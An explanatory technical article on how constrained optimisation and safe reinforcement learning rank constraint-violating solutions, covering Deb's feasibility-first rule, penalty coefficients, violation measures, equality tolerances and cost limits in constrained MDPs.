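# How constrained optimisation and safe reinforcement learning rank solutions that violate constraints

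## Constraints, violations and why an order is needed

Constrained optimisation is the branch of mathematics and computer science that looks for the best solution to a problem among those that meet a set of conditions, called constraints. A factory, for instance, wants the cheapest production plan that still fills every order. Safe reinforcement learning applies the same idea to programs that learn by trial and error. For example, a robot should reach its goals quickly while keeping its collisions under some limit. In both fields, computers generate many solutions while searching for a good one, and often a large share of them break at least one constraint, so someone has to decide how to rank them. The usual convention, the feasibility-first rule, ranks every solution that meets the constraints above every solution that does not.

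### The parts of a constrained problem

The diet problem is a standard textbook example, used in Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*. A person chooses how much of each of n foods to buy. Each food has a price and contains known amounts of various nutrients. A healthy diet needs at least a certain quantity of each nutrient, and the task is to find the cheapest one.

The total price is the objective, the function f that gives each solution its score. Here lower is better. (A problem that asks for the highest score becomes a problem of this kind when one flips the sign.) The nutrient requirements are inequality constraints, which mathematicians write as g(x) ≤ 0: the required amount of protein minus the amount in diet x must not exceed zero. An equality constraint, h(x) = 0, demands an exact value, for instance a diet of exactly 2,000 kilocalories. Hellwig and Beyer (2018), in *Benchmarking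 Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization*, put the general problem in this form:

minimise f(x)
subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, l
and hⱼ(x) = 0 for j = 1, …, k,
with x in S.

S is the search space, usually a box with a lower and an upper bound for every variable. A solution is feasible if it meets all the constraints and infeasible otherwise. The feasible solutions form the feasible set.

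Search programs that work by sampling rarely satisfy an equality constraint exactly, so benchmarks treat it as met when |h(x)| ≤ δ, where δ is a small tolerance that differs between benchmarks. The boundary of the feasible set is therefore partly a matter of convention, and a diet of 1,999.9999 kilocalories can be feasible in one benchmark and infeasible in another.

Constraint violation is a number ν(x) that is zero for feasible solutions and positive for infeasible ones. It is usually the sum of the amounts by which a solution misses each constraint, so a diet ten grams short of protein has a larger violation than one that is one gram short. But Hellwig and Beyer find several definitions in the literature and note that the choice is essentially up to the search algorithm's designer.

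### The problem statement orders only feasible solutions

Boyd and Vandenberghe define optimality using only feasible points. The optimal value is the greatest lower bound of the objective over these points, and an optimal solution is a feasible point that attains it. For problems with several objectives, one feasible point "dominates" another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If a problem has no feasible point, they set the optimal value to infinity, which shows that the problem is infeasible but doesn't identify a least bad solution.

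So by this definition, the cheaper of two healthy diets is better. But the definition doesn't determine whether a diet one gram short of protein is better than one forty grams short. It also doesn't determine whether a cheap diet one gram short is better than an overpriced healthy one. Neither of those can be optimal, so the fact that infeasible solutions are never optimal doesn't mean they rank last. Any order over such pairs is an addition to the problem and has to be justified on other grounds.

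The technical literature treats the order as a separate step. Hellwig and Beyer state the problem, define violation, and only then introduce an "order relation" that can compare any two solutions. *Analyzing design principles for competitive evolution strategies in constrained search spaces* (2024) explains that an order is needed because each candidate has both an objective value and a violation value, and these pairs can't be ranked without a rule for comparing them.

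### Three uses of an order

The rule has three different jobs, and a good rule for one of them may be a poor rule for another.

One purpose of an order is to steer the search. Many of the programs in this field are evolutionary algorithms, which hold a population of candidate solutions, keep the better ones, alter them at random or combine them, and repeat. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello (2011), in *Constraint-handling in nature-inspired numerical optimization*, report that designers normally assume the first population may contain no feasible candidates. If it contains none, an algorithm that discards every infeasible candidate (the "death penalty") has nothing left to improve. Michalewicz, in *The Significance of the Evaluation Function in Evolutionary Algorithms*, adds that in many problems the optimum lies on the boundary between feasible and infeasible solutions, and that infeasible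 candidates are useful during the search because they let it approach the optimum from more directions.

An order is also needed to choose the final answer. When the computing budget runs out, the program returns one solution, which the user will build, buy or run. A solution that narrowly violates a constraint may have been very useful during the search but be worthless or illegal as the final answer. Guiding the search and choosing the answer can conflict within a single algorithm. Many evolutionary algorithms copy their best candidate unchanged into the next generation, and Michalewicz, in *Heuristic Methods for Evolutionary Computation Techniques*, asks whether that should be the best feasible candidate or the best one overall. He also doubts that a feasible candidate far from the optimum always deserves a better score than an infeasible one close to it. This doubt is persuasive when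 applied to search, but it gives a user no reason to accept the infeasible candidate as the final answer.

An order is also needed to compare algorithms. A benchmark runs several algorithms on the same problems and ranks their results, so its ranking rule determines which research looks like progress. According to Hellwig and Beyer, the competitions at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation, whose test problems are the most widely used in this area, commonly rank results with the feasibility-first rule.

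### Four candidates

Take four candidate solutions to a minimisation problem with a single constraint.

| Candidate | Objective (lower is better) | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0.01 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 9 | 0.5 |

B has a lower objective and a smaller violation than D, so any rule that prefers less of each ranks B above D. In each of the other five pairs, the candidate with the better objective has the larger violation. Of the 24 possible orderings of the four candidates, 12 place B above D, and the table alone gives no reason to reject any of those 12.

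Suppose now that the candidates are production plans. The objective is the cost in thousands of euros, and the violation is the number of working hours beyond an agreed maximum. A manager for whom the maximum is a safety law will choose A, the only legal plan, and might order the others by how far they break the law, which gives A, B, D, C. A second manager can buy extra hours for 100 euros each. For her, C costs 2,300 euros in total and A costs 10,000, and her order is C, B, D, A. A third has to bring in an outside crew at 3,000 euros an hour. B then costs 4,030 euros, A 10,000, D 10,500 and C 11,000, so the order is B, A, D, C. None of the managers is mistaken, because the right order depends on what an hour over the maximum means for each of them, and the table doesn't contain that information.

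The second and third managers' calculations are not always possible. Le Digabel and Wild classify constraints by properties that affect this in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (2015). A constraint is relaxable if the objective can still be reliably evaluated when a solution breaks it, as *Towards a Systematic Development Process of Optimization Methods* (2016) explains. A work-hour limit is relaxable because a plan that exceeds it still has a meaningful cost. If the constraint instead forbids negative quantities of steel, the "4" in B's row may be meaningless. Constraints also differ in whether they are quantifiable. If a constraint returns only yes or no, B, C and D all look equally infeasible. The worst case is a hidden constraint, which is not stated in the problem and is discovered only when, say, a simulation crashes.

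Even when the violation is measured accurately, its size can be a poor guide to which solution is better. Michalewicz describes a knapsack with a capacity of 99 and two overfull loads of equal profit, one weighing 100 and the other 105. The lighter load has the smaller violation, yet he finds it hard to argue that it is the better candidate. Suppose the load of 100 consists of five items weighing 20 each. Making it fit then means removing a fifth of its weight. If the load of 105 includes a low-profit item weighing 6, removing that item alone brings the load to exactly 99.

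### Policies, costs and limits

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The solutions are policies. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in every state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward of an episode, usually averaged over many episodes.

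A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, the cost, and a limit on it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it as the standard formalism for safe learning and published a set of simulated robot tasks, Safety Gym, built around it. With J_r(π) for the expected return of policy π and J_c(π) for its expected episodic cost, the problem is

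maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

This is the general problem from above with one inequality constraint, J_c(π) − d ≤ 0, and with policies in place of diets. In the Safety Gym tasks, the cost is 1 at every time step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or knocking over a vase, and 0 otherwise. A human designer sets the cost limit d. A limit of 25 allows an average of up to 25 unsafe steps per episode. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a recent and much faster benchmark of the same type, uses d = 25 and counts a policy as safe when its episodic cost stays below that.

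Consider two policies under a limit of 25.

| Policy | Return (higher is better) | Episodic cost |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 24.9 |
| Y | 20 | 25.4 |

X is feasible. Y collects ten times the reward for half a unit of extra cost, but it exceeds the limit by 0.4 and is therefore infeasible. If the designer had set the limit at 26, both would be feasible and Y would clearly rank first.

There is a serious case for giving the limit this much influence. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further no longer makes a system usefully safer, and that the cost limit represents this point. This explains why a policy with a cost of 5 earns no extra credit over X, but it gives less reason to treat 25.4 as much worse than 24.9, since both figures count the same sort of unsafe step. The costs are also estimates. Tomilin and colleagues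 average over 128 episodes, and if cost varies a lot between episodes, a gap of 0.4 could well be due to chance. Because the limit applies to an average, X may also have individual episodes far above 25.

### Learning a constraint by breaking it

A computer can work out that a production plan runs three hours over the maximum before anyone carries it out. A reinforcement learning agent, however, usually starts without knowing which states violate a constraint, and it finds out by visiting them. This does no harm in a simulator, but on a real robot the violation has already happened by the time the agent learns about it. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that an agent without a model of the environment has to learn safety by trial and error, and so may violate the constraints in its early interactions.

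No agent, however careful, can avoid this without some prior knowledge. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, discuss the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two actions has unbounded positive reward and the other has unbounded negative reward. The agent has no way to tell them apart, so it can only guess.

Their impossibility result shows that caution can also lead to large losses. In each of T rounds, an agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward of at most 1 that may be arbitrarily negative. It knows that acting has a positive reward in one familiar situation and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. Every situation it meets lies at distance T. The agent could therefore be in a good world, where acting always gives a reward of 1, or a bad one, where acting in the situations it meets gives 1 − LT. It can't learn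 which by abstaining. If it ever acts, it loses at least LT − 1 in the bad world, and if it never acts, it misses out on a total reward of T in the good one. Both losses grow linearly with T, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) contains a similar result for explicit constraints. Suppose an agent starts with a set of actions it knows to be safe, and even complete knowledge of the constraint on those actions would not prove any other action safe. If the agent must guarantee safety in every round, it can never leave the starting set, and it falls short of the best safe action by at least a fixed amount each round.

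Prior knowledge can help an agent avoid violations while it learns. Liaw and Plaut list the assumptions that earlier work relies on: the agent knows the exact constraint, has a safe action to fall back on, or can ask a human mentor. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) improves on earlier CMDP algorithms, which allowed the total violation to grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. If the agent knows one strictly safe policy, meaning one whose cost is below the limit by some margin, it can learn with zero violation, with arbitrarily high probability, while its total shortfall in reward still grows only at about that square-root rate. If a strictly safe policy exists but the agent doesn't know which one it is, the paper's algorithm keeps the total violation bounded, but not necessarily at zero.

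An agent without such knowledge may have to commit some violations during training to find out where the constraint lies. Two algorithms can therefore end with equally safe policies after very different amounts of harm. The final return and cost don't reflect this difference, so researchers track it with separate measures such as the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training.

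## The rule that every feasible solution beats every infeasible one

Researchers often call the feasibility-first rule "Deb's rule", after the engineer Kalyanmoy Deb. He proposed it to steer a search in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (Deb, 1998; journal version Deb, 2000). People now also use the rule to choose final answers and to rank algorithms, but only some of Deb's reasons apply to those uses.

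### Three comparisons and a formula

A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm that makes new candidate solutions by combining pairs of old ones (crossover) and making small random changes (mutation). Deb's algorithm picks each parent by drawing two candidates from the population and keeping the better one (tournament selection). The two candidates can be both feasible, both infeasible, or one of each.

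- If both candidates are feasible, the one with the better objective wins.
- If only one of them is feasible, that one wins.
- If neither is feasible, the one with the smaller constraint violation wins.

None of these comparisons weighs objective against violation. Deb also writes the rule as a single fitness function, to be minimised:

F(x) = f(x) if x is feasible
F(x) = f_max + ν(x) if x is infeasible

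Here f_max is the objective value of the worst feasible candidate in the current population, and ν(x) is the sum of x's constraint violations. If the population contains no feasible candidate, f_max is zero and ν(x) alone determines the ranking.

Suppose the population is the four production plans A to D from the previous section. Only A is feasible, with a cost of 10 (thousand euros), so f_max is 10. A then scores 10, B scores 10.01, D scores 10.5 and C scores 13, so the order is A, B, D, C. Plan B exceeds the agreed working hours by 0.01 hours (36 seconds) and would save 6,000 euros, but it still ranks below A. The costs of B, C and D don't affect their scores, so C would come last even if it cost nothing.

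The score of an infeasible candidate depends on the rest of the population. If someone adds a legal plan E that costs 50,000 euros, f_max rises to 50 and B's score becomes 50.01. B then loses to E as well, although E costs more than twelve times as much. Tournaments between the original four have the same winners as before, because their scores stay in the same order and a tournament depends only on which score is lower.

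### Earlier and later versions

Others had ranked candidates this way before Deb. He cites a 1992 personal communication from David Goldberg for the three criteria, and he says that Powell and Skolnick (1993) had already proposed a method that satisfies them in *Using Genetic Algorithms in Engineering Design Optimization with Non-Linear Constraints*. Coello Coello (2002) traces Powell and Skolnick's idea to a 1989 suggestion by Richardson and colleagues in the survey *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*. According to the survey, Powell and Skolnick rescaled the scores so that every feasible solution scored below 1 and every infeasible one above 1.

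Deb and Coello Coello disagree about how Powell and Skolnick scored infeasible solutions. In Deb's account, Powell and Skolnick started from the penalised objective, f(x) + Rν(x), where R is the penalty coefficient. They then raised all the infeasible scores by the same amount, so that the best infeasible score equalled the worst feasible one. With R = 1, the penalised objectives of B, C and D are 4.01, 5 and 9.5, so C beats D. With R = 3, they are 4.03, 11 and 10.5, so D beats C. No value of R can rank an infeasible plan above A, but R still affects the order of the plans below A. In Coello Coello's account, the score of an infeasible solution doesn't include the objective, so R scales every violation equally and can't change the order.

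The disagreement matters because Deb's main criticism of the older method applies only to the version he describes. If the objective affects how infeasible candidates are ranked, a search may settle on an infeasible point with a very good objective and never reach the feasible set. Deb shows this on a two-variable problem whose feasible set is a thin crescent covering about 0.7% of the search space. The best objective value is 0 without the constraints and 13.59 with them. He ran the same genetic algorithm 50 times with each method. Every run with his rule found a feasible solution, but 11 runs with his version of Powell and Skolnick's method and R = 1 found none, and one of those ended at an infeasible point with an objective of 0.42. Deb and Agrawal, in *A Niched-Penalty Approach for Constraint Handling in Genetic Algorithms*, report that 29 of the 50 runs with the rule came within 1% of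 the optimum, against 17 with the older method.

On a second problem, with 38 constraints, Deb found that Powell and Skolnick's method did about as well as his own once R was large. These results show that the new order spares the user the search for a suitable R, which was Deb's stated aim, but not that it is better than the old order with a well-chosen R.

Jiménez and Verdegay proposed another version, which ranks infeasible candidates by their largest single violation instead of the sum. Coello Coello notes how similar the two rules are. They can disagree only when both candidates are infeasible. For example, a plan that breaks one constraint by 3 ranks above a plan that breaks two constraints by 2 each under the sum rule, because its total violation is 3 rather than 4. Under the largest-violation rule it ranks below, because its largest violation is 3 rather than 2.

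NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that looks for good trade-offs between several objectives, extends the rule with a definition called constrained domination. Solution x constrained-dominates solution y if x is feasible and y is not, if both are infeasible and x has the smaller total violation, or if both are feasible and x dominates y in the ordinary sense. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues, 2022) lists this as the "constraint dominance principle".

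Suppose a factory wants a production plan that is cheap and fast. If one feasible plan is cheaper and another is faster, neither dominates, and the algorithm keeps both for the manager to choose from. But a plan that exceeds the limit on working hours by one minute loses to both, even if it is cheaper and faster than either, because no gain in an objective can make up for violating a constraint.

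### The welded-beam experiment

Deb's case against penalties rests largely on one engineering problem, designing a welded beam at the lowest cost. The designer chooses four dimensions of the weld and the beam. Five constraints limit the stress in the weld, the stress in the beam and how far the beam bends, require enough resistance to buckling, and forbid a weld thicker than the beam. The best published design at the time cost 2.381.

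Deb began with an ordinary penalty method, which adds the squared violations, multiplied by the coefficient R, to the cost. The genetic algorithm stored each dimension as a string of 10 bits and kept a population of 80 candidates for 500 generations, or 40,080 evaluations per run. He ran the algorithm 50 times for each of several values of R, starting from a different population each time. He then tried his own rule on the same problem, both with the binary encoding and with a "real-coded" algorithm that works directly on the numbers. Some of these runs also used niching, a technique that stops the feasible candidates from becoming too similar.

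| Ranking method | Encoding | Outcome of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, R = 1 | Binary | 13 runs found no feasible design; 3 came within 10% of the best-known cost |
| Penalty, large R | Binary | Every run found a feasible design, but most ended over 50% from the best-known cost |
| Rule, with niching | Binary | Best cost 3.82, median 8.90, worst 14.30 |
| Rule, with niching | Real-coded | 28 runs came within 1% of the best-known cost |
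| Rule, with mutation and longer runs | Real-coded | All 50 runs came within 0.1% |

The two penalty results have different causes. With R = 1, the penalty for breaking a constraint is so small that it barely pushes the algorithm towards the feasible set. With a large R, the first feasible design to appear has such an advantage over the rest of the population that its copies multiply. Unless other feasible designs turn up soon, the whole population gathers around it, however expensive it is. A suitable value of R in between may well exist. An earlier study using a binary genetic algorithm with penalties had found a design costing 2.43, about 2% above the best. But the user has to find that value of R by trial and error, which Deb argues takes many runs.

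Deb changed the encoding as well as the constraint handling in the last two rows of the table, so the improvement there can't be credited to the rule alone. The fairest comparison is between the penalty rows and the binary row with the rule, which shows no visible gain from the rule. The best design in that binary row cost 60% more than the best-known one, and no binary run with the rule came within 50%, with or without niching. Deb attributes the difference between his binary and real-coded results to the encoding. He thinks binary crossover is poor at producing feasible children from feasible parents and at keeping the feasible candidates varied.

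One reason to expect this result is that a large enough penalty coefficient ranks every feasible candidate in a population above every infeasible one, just as the rule does. If the penalty is R times the violation, any R above 600 puts plans A to D in the order A, B, D, C. The first feasible design found therefore has an enormous advantage under the rule too, and something else has to prevent its copies from taking over the population.

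### What the rule needs in order to work

Deb is open about this. The rule is one part of his method, and he names three conditions for the whole to succeed.

The constraints need a common scale before their violations are added. In the beam problem, the weld stress may not exceed 13,600 and the bending may not exceed 0.25, so in a plain sum a negligible excess of stress would outweigh a severe excess of bending. Deb therefore normalises the constraints, for instance by dividing the stress by 13,600, so that each violation becomes a fraction of its limit. The rule has no coefficient for weighing violations against the objective, but it does depend on the relative weights of the violations, which the normalisation sets.

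The second condition is that the algorithm keeps a population of candidates. Deb says that the approach doesn't suit classical methods, which move a single point through the search space, because it relies on comparing candidates in pairs. This is too strong as a general claim, since a simple hill-climbing program, which proposes a small change and keeps it if the result is better, could use the three comparisons to decide what "better" means. But many classical methods also need the slope of the objective at the current point. Deb's formula works poorly for them because the value of F depends on a population that they don't have, and it can jump at the edge of the feasible set.

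The last condition, diversity, is needed because of the takeover problem. Each candidate in Deb's tournaments takes part twice per generation, so a lone feasible candidate wins twice and leaves two copies. If crossover and mutation left those copies intact, they would fill a population of 80 within about ten of a run's 500 generations. Deb's remedy is niching. When two feasible candidates meet, the algorithm first measures the distance between them. If the distance exceeds a set threshold, it doesn't compare them and looks for a closer opponent. If it finds none after checking a number of candidates equal to a quarter of the population, the original candidate wins by default. Deb's most successful runs used niching, so for much of the search they skipped one of his three comparisons, the one between two feasible candidates. A design in a remote part of the feasible set can therefore survive,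 even though the rule alone would rank it below a design elsewhere with a better objective value.

Coello Coello considers the need for niching the method's weak point, because niching takes considerable computation and adds a new parameter. Rahimi and colleagues see the main problem as loss of diversity, which leads to premature convergence. However, Deb used the same niching settings wherever he applied niching in his nine test problems, so he avoided the problem-by-problem tuning that penalties require. His results were still uneven. On a problem with three equality constraints, niching alone helped little, and only 19 of 50 runs came within 1% of the optimum when mutation was added.

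### Four reasons for putting feasible solutions first

Deb's papers and the surrounding literature contain four separate reasons for the rule.

Deb writes that an infeasible solution "simply cannot be implemented in practice". Where this is literally true, it is a very good reason to rank every feasible final answer above every infeasible one. For example, no saving in steel can make up for a beam that breaks under its load.

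That reason is much weaker during the search, where candidates matter only for the new candidates they help produce. Farmani and Wright (2003), in *Self-Adaptive Fitness Formulation for Constrained Optimization*, start from this and reach the opposite policy. Like Michalewicz, they want the search to use both sides of the feasibility boundary, so they designed their method to keep slightly infeasible candidates fit if they have low objective values. They think candidates far outside the feasible set carry little useful information.

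The argument that infeasible solutions are useless doesn't fully explain Deb's rule, which also ranks them by the size of their violation. If uselessness were all that mattered, every infeasible beam would be equally bad. Deb prefers smaller violations because this helps the search by leading the population towards the feasible set. In the problem with equality constraints, he also set the tolerance himself, at 0.001, so the line between useful and useless solutions was partly his choice.

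**The objective of an infeasible solution is unnecessary or meaningless.** Deb observes that a designer usually checks first whether a design is feasible and doesn't compute its cost if it isn't. The formula for F likewise never uses the objective of an infeasible candidate. This can save a lot of time during a search if the constraints are quick to check and the objective takes hours to simulate. It saves little in the beam problem, where the cost is a short formula and the stresses take more work to compute. It saves nothing when one simulation produces both the objective and the constraint values, as in reinforcement learning, where an episode yields both a return and a cost.

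Not knowing the cost of a design is no evidence that the cost is high, so the saving alone is no reason to apply the rule to final answers. But if the constraint isn't relaxable, such as one that forbids negative quantities of steel, a design that violates it has no meaningful objective value to weigh against the violation. Both the search and the final choice then have to rank designs without that value, as the rule does. The rule still needs a measure of violation, so if a simulation crashes without returning any numbers, it can only put the candidate last.

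**The rule has no penalty coefficient to tune.** This is an advantage for someone running a search, as the 13 failed runs with R = 1 show. It gives little support for using the rule to rank final answers, because the programmer's convenience is not a reason for the user to prefer plan A to plan B.

"Penalty coefficient" can mean two different numbers. One is a setting that makes a search work, and its value has no meaning outside the program. The other is a price, such as the 100 euros that the second manager in the previous section pays for an extra hour. Avoiding the setting saves trouble, but without the price we lose the information that should decide between A and B.

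**Under this rule, the answer will be feasible if the search found any feasible solution.** Methods with a moderate penalty can't guarantee this. With the third manager's price of 3,000 euros an hour, for instance, the infeasible plan B comes first. Hinterding and Michalewicz, in *Your Brains and My Beauty*, consider it a serious drawback of some methods that they may return an infeasible solution.

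This is the best reason to apply the rule to final answers when the limit is firm, but it doesn't require the rule during the search. A program can rank candidates in any order during the search, keep a separate record of the best feasible one so far, and return that one at the end. Its answer will be feasible under the same condition, which is that the search finds at least one feasible candidate.

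The promise also holds only if the search finds a feasible solution, which the rule doesn't guarantee. In Deb's tests on the problem with 38 constraints, the binary version of his algorithm found no feasible solution in 9 of 50 runs. Deb and Agrawal report one such failure in 50 runs for the real-coded version, on a problem with eight variables. Coello Coello warns that methods of this type will fail when the feasible set is a tiny part of the search space, unless the user supplies a feasible starting point. He also describes how the population can get stuck when the feasible set consists of several separate pieces. The objective has no influence while no candidate is feasible, so the search enters the set more or less at random. The population may enter the wrong piece and be unable to leave, since every route to a better piece runs through infeasible candidates, which lose every comparison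 with feasible ones.

### Soft limits, estimates and negotiable budgets

The rule is easiest to accept for a beam, because its limits come from physics and a computer can calculate its stresses exactly, but many constraints lack these properties.

A soft limit is one that people may exceed if they accept the consequences, like the second manager's working hours. Plan C can be carried out and has a well-defined cost, so the first two reasons don't apply. The rule still returns a plan within the hours, but this manager ends up paying for A when C would have been far cheaper, even with the overtime. The sum of cost and overtime is the better measure for choosing the final answer. During the search, the rule still saves the user from tuning a coefficient, but it pulls the population towards plans that this manager doesn't want.

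The rule works better with a negotiable budget, but only after the budget has been settled. Suppose a department has 10,000 euros for a project and its director would approve 10,200 for a good enough reason. The department needs to know what the additional 200 euros would buy, but the rule picks the best plan for 10,000 and ranks every plan for 10,200 below the worst plan that fits the budget. Using the rule during the search makes this worse, because the algorithm then doesn't select for better plans just above the budget, and the department may never see a good one. The department would do better to run the search for several budgets and show the director the best plan for each. Once the director has settled on a figure, the rule is a reasonable way to choose the plan, since anything above that figure will no longer get approval.

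A different problem arises when feasibility is estimated, as with the cost of a policy in reinforcement learning. The limit may be absolute, but the measurement is uncertain, so the rule can guarantee only that its answer looked feasible in the test. Suppose the cost limit is 25, a policy's true average cost is 26, and the estimate has a standard error of 1. The policy will pass the test about 16% of the time. If a search produces ten such policies and tests each independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 82%. If breaking the limit allows a higher return, the rule will rank a policy that passed by luck above all the truly safe ones.

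A safety margin fixes much of this. If a policy's estimated cost must be below 23 to pass, each of the ten has about a 0.1% chance of passing, and the chance that any of them passes falls to roughly 1%. However, many feasible policies with a true cost of 23 to 25 will also fail. With such a margin, the rule remains a defensible way to choose a final answer under a firm limit. But during the search, noise makes the rule erratic, because a small error can move a policy near the limit from above every infeasible policy to below every feasible one, and the next test can move it back.

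## Measuring how badly a solution violates its constraints

When neither candidate is feasible, Deb's rule prefers the one with the smaller constraint violation. With one constraint, a plan that runs one hour over the limit beats a plan that runs three hours over. But a design with five constraints can have five violations, and the programmer has to combine them into a single number before comparing designs.

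### From several violations to one number

The usual first step is to measure the violation of each constraint gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 separately, as vᵢ(x) = max(0, gᵢ(x)). Any constraint the solution satisfies counts as zero, so slack in one constraint can't offset a violation of another. There are at least five ways to combine these values across m constraints.

| Measure | Formula | What it treats as worse |
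|---|---|---|
| Sum | v₁ + … + vₘ | A larger total excess, however it is spread |
| Sum of squares | v₁² + … + vₘ² | A large excess on one constraint, more than several small ones |
| Largest | max(v₁, …, vₘ) | A larger worst excess, whatever the others are |
| Mean | (v₁ + … + vₘ) / m | The same as the sum, within one problem |
| Number broken | how many vᵢ exceed 0 | More broken constraints, by whatever amount |

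*Characterization of Constrained Continuous Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) reports that the sum of the constraint violations is by far the most common measure, and that another definition would have changed its analysis. An example with three designs, each with five constraints, shows how much the choice of definition can matter.

| Design | Violations | Sum | Sum of squares | Largest | Mean | Number broken |
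|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1 |
| S | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 3 |
| T | 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 2 |

Each design ranks first under at least one measure. Summing the violations gives the order T, R, S, and summing their squares gives T, S, R. Ranking by the largest violation gives S, T, R, and ranking by the number of broken constraints gives R, T, S.

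The mean always ranks the three designs in the same order as the sum here, because all three face the same five constraints. It is meant to make figures from different problems comparable. But if someone adds five constraints that every design easily meets, R's mean violation drops from 0.10 to 0.05, although R is no closer to being feasible.

The crudest measure is the number of constraints a solution breaks. Chehouri, Younes and colleagues (2016), in *A Constraint-Handling Technique for Genetic Algorithms using a Violation Factor*, rank infeasible designs by the share of constraints they break and use the sum of the violations only to settle ties. A design that reaches ten times one limit therefore ranks above one that exceeds two limits by 1%. This could make sense if every broken constraint required a separate permit, but it is an odd way to judge a beam, where the size of a violation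 matters. The competitions at the Congress on Evolutionary Computation take some account of size by reporting how many constraints a solution breaks by more than 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, as Hellwig and Beyer describe.

The amount of violation may matter less to a search than one would expect. In *Do We Really Need to Use Constraint Violation*, Li, Li and Li (2022) replaced the violation with a crisp value in four widely used algorithms for problems with several objectives, for cases where the constraint functions are unknown. Performance did not change significantly on either synthetic or real-world test problems. This result applies only to guiding a search, and only to those four algorithms. If a search ends without any feasible solution, the user still needs to know which solution came closest to satisfying the constraints.

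### A stress limit and a bending limit

All of these measures except the count depend on the constraints' units, which is why Deb normalised the constraints on the welded beam. They included limits of 13,600 pounds per square inch (psi) on the stress in the weld and 0.25 inches on the bending. Suppose design P has a stress of 13,736 psi, design Q bends by 0.5 inches, and both meet every other constraint.

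| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Excess | 136 psi of stress | 0.25 inches of bending |
| Raw sum | 136 | 0.25 |
| Sum after dividing by the limits | 0.01 | 1 |

The raw sum ranks Q far ahead of P, although Q bends twice as far as allowed and P exceeds its limit by only 1%. The ranking also depends on the units. In megapascals and millimetres, P's excess is 0.94 and Q's is 6.35, so P would rank first.

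Dividing each violation by its limit ranks P first whatever the units, but it assumes that a 1% excess is equally serious for every constraint. P is probably usable if the stress limit includes a generous safety factor. But if the weld tears at 13,600 psi, P may be the more dangerous of the two beams, since a beam that sags too far can still hold its load.

Some constraints also have a limit of zero, so a violation can't be divided by the limit. For example, a weld must not be thicker than the beam, so the weld's thickness minus the beam's must not exceed zero. *Variable Functioning and Its Application to Large Scale Steel Frame Design Optimization* (2022) instead divides each violation by the largest one seen so far for the same constraint. Every scaled violation then lies between 0 and 1, but the ranking depends on which designs the search has already tried. Suppose the largest violations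 so far are 680 psi and 5 inches. P scores 136/680 = 0.2 and Q scores 0.25/5 = 0.05, so Q ranks higher. If the search then tries a design that exceeds the stress limit by 13,600 psi, P's score falls to 0.01 and P ranks higher.

### How close to equal is equal enough

Equality constraints bring in another choice, the tolerance δ within which a solution counts as meeting them. Hellwig and Beyer report that the competitions of 2006, 2010 and 2017 all used δ = 0.0001. Deb's 0.001 was ten times looser. The choice can reverse a ranking, as with these three solutions to a minimisation problem:

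| Solution | Objective | Deviation from equality |
|---|---|---|
| U | 12 | 0.00005 |
| V | 10 | 0.0005 |
| W | 8 | 0.005 |

The tolerance δ can change which solution ranks first. With δ = 0.0001, only U is feasible, and the feasibility-first rule gives the order U, V, W. With δ = 0.001, V is also feasible and ranks above U because its objective is better. With δ = 0.01, all three are feasible and the order is W, V, U.

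A search can also exploit the tolerance. If a diet must contain exactly 2,000 kilocalories and food costs money, the cheapest diet that passes with δ = 0.0001 will usually contain 1,999.9999 kilocalories and cost very slightly less than any diet that meets the constraint exactly. The saving is trivial, but it grows if someone writes the constraint in thousands of kilocalories without changing δ, because 0.0001 then represents a tenth of a kilocalorie.

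Researchers also differ on how to measure the violation of an equality constraint once a solution is outside the tolerance δ. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization*, count only the excess, |h(x)| − δ. Hellwig and Beyer, in *A Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy for Constrained Real-Parameter Optimization*, count the whole deviation, |h(x)|, so the violation jumps from zero to just over δ as soon as a solution leaves the tolerance. The choice can change which solution ranks higher. For example, if δ = 0.0001, a solution that misses one equality by 0.00015 has a total excess of 0.00005, and a solution that misses two equalities by 0.00012 each has a total excess of 0.00004, so the second ranks higher. Their total deviations are 0.00015 and 0.00024, so the first ranks higher if the whole deviation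 is counted. The two formulas never differ by more than δ per constraint, so the choice matters only for solutions that are almost feasible.

Combining a tolerance with normalisation can have a much larger effect. Chehouri and colleagues divide each equality's deviation by its tolerance and subtract 1. With δ = 0.0001, a deviation of 0.01 then counts as a violation of 99, while design Q's doubled bending counts as 1. In a plain sum, the equality constraints would far outweigh all the others. *Enhanced Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithm based on Decomposition* (2014), which schedules power stations, instead applies one tolerance of 0.000001 to the total of all normalised violations. Many deviations that would each be acceptable alone can then add up to an infeasible schedule.

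### What a limit on a policy can mean

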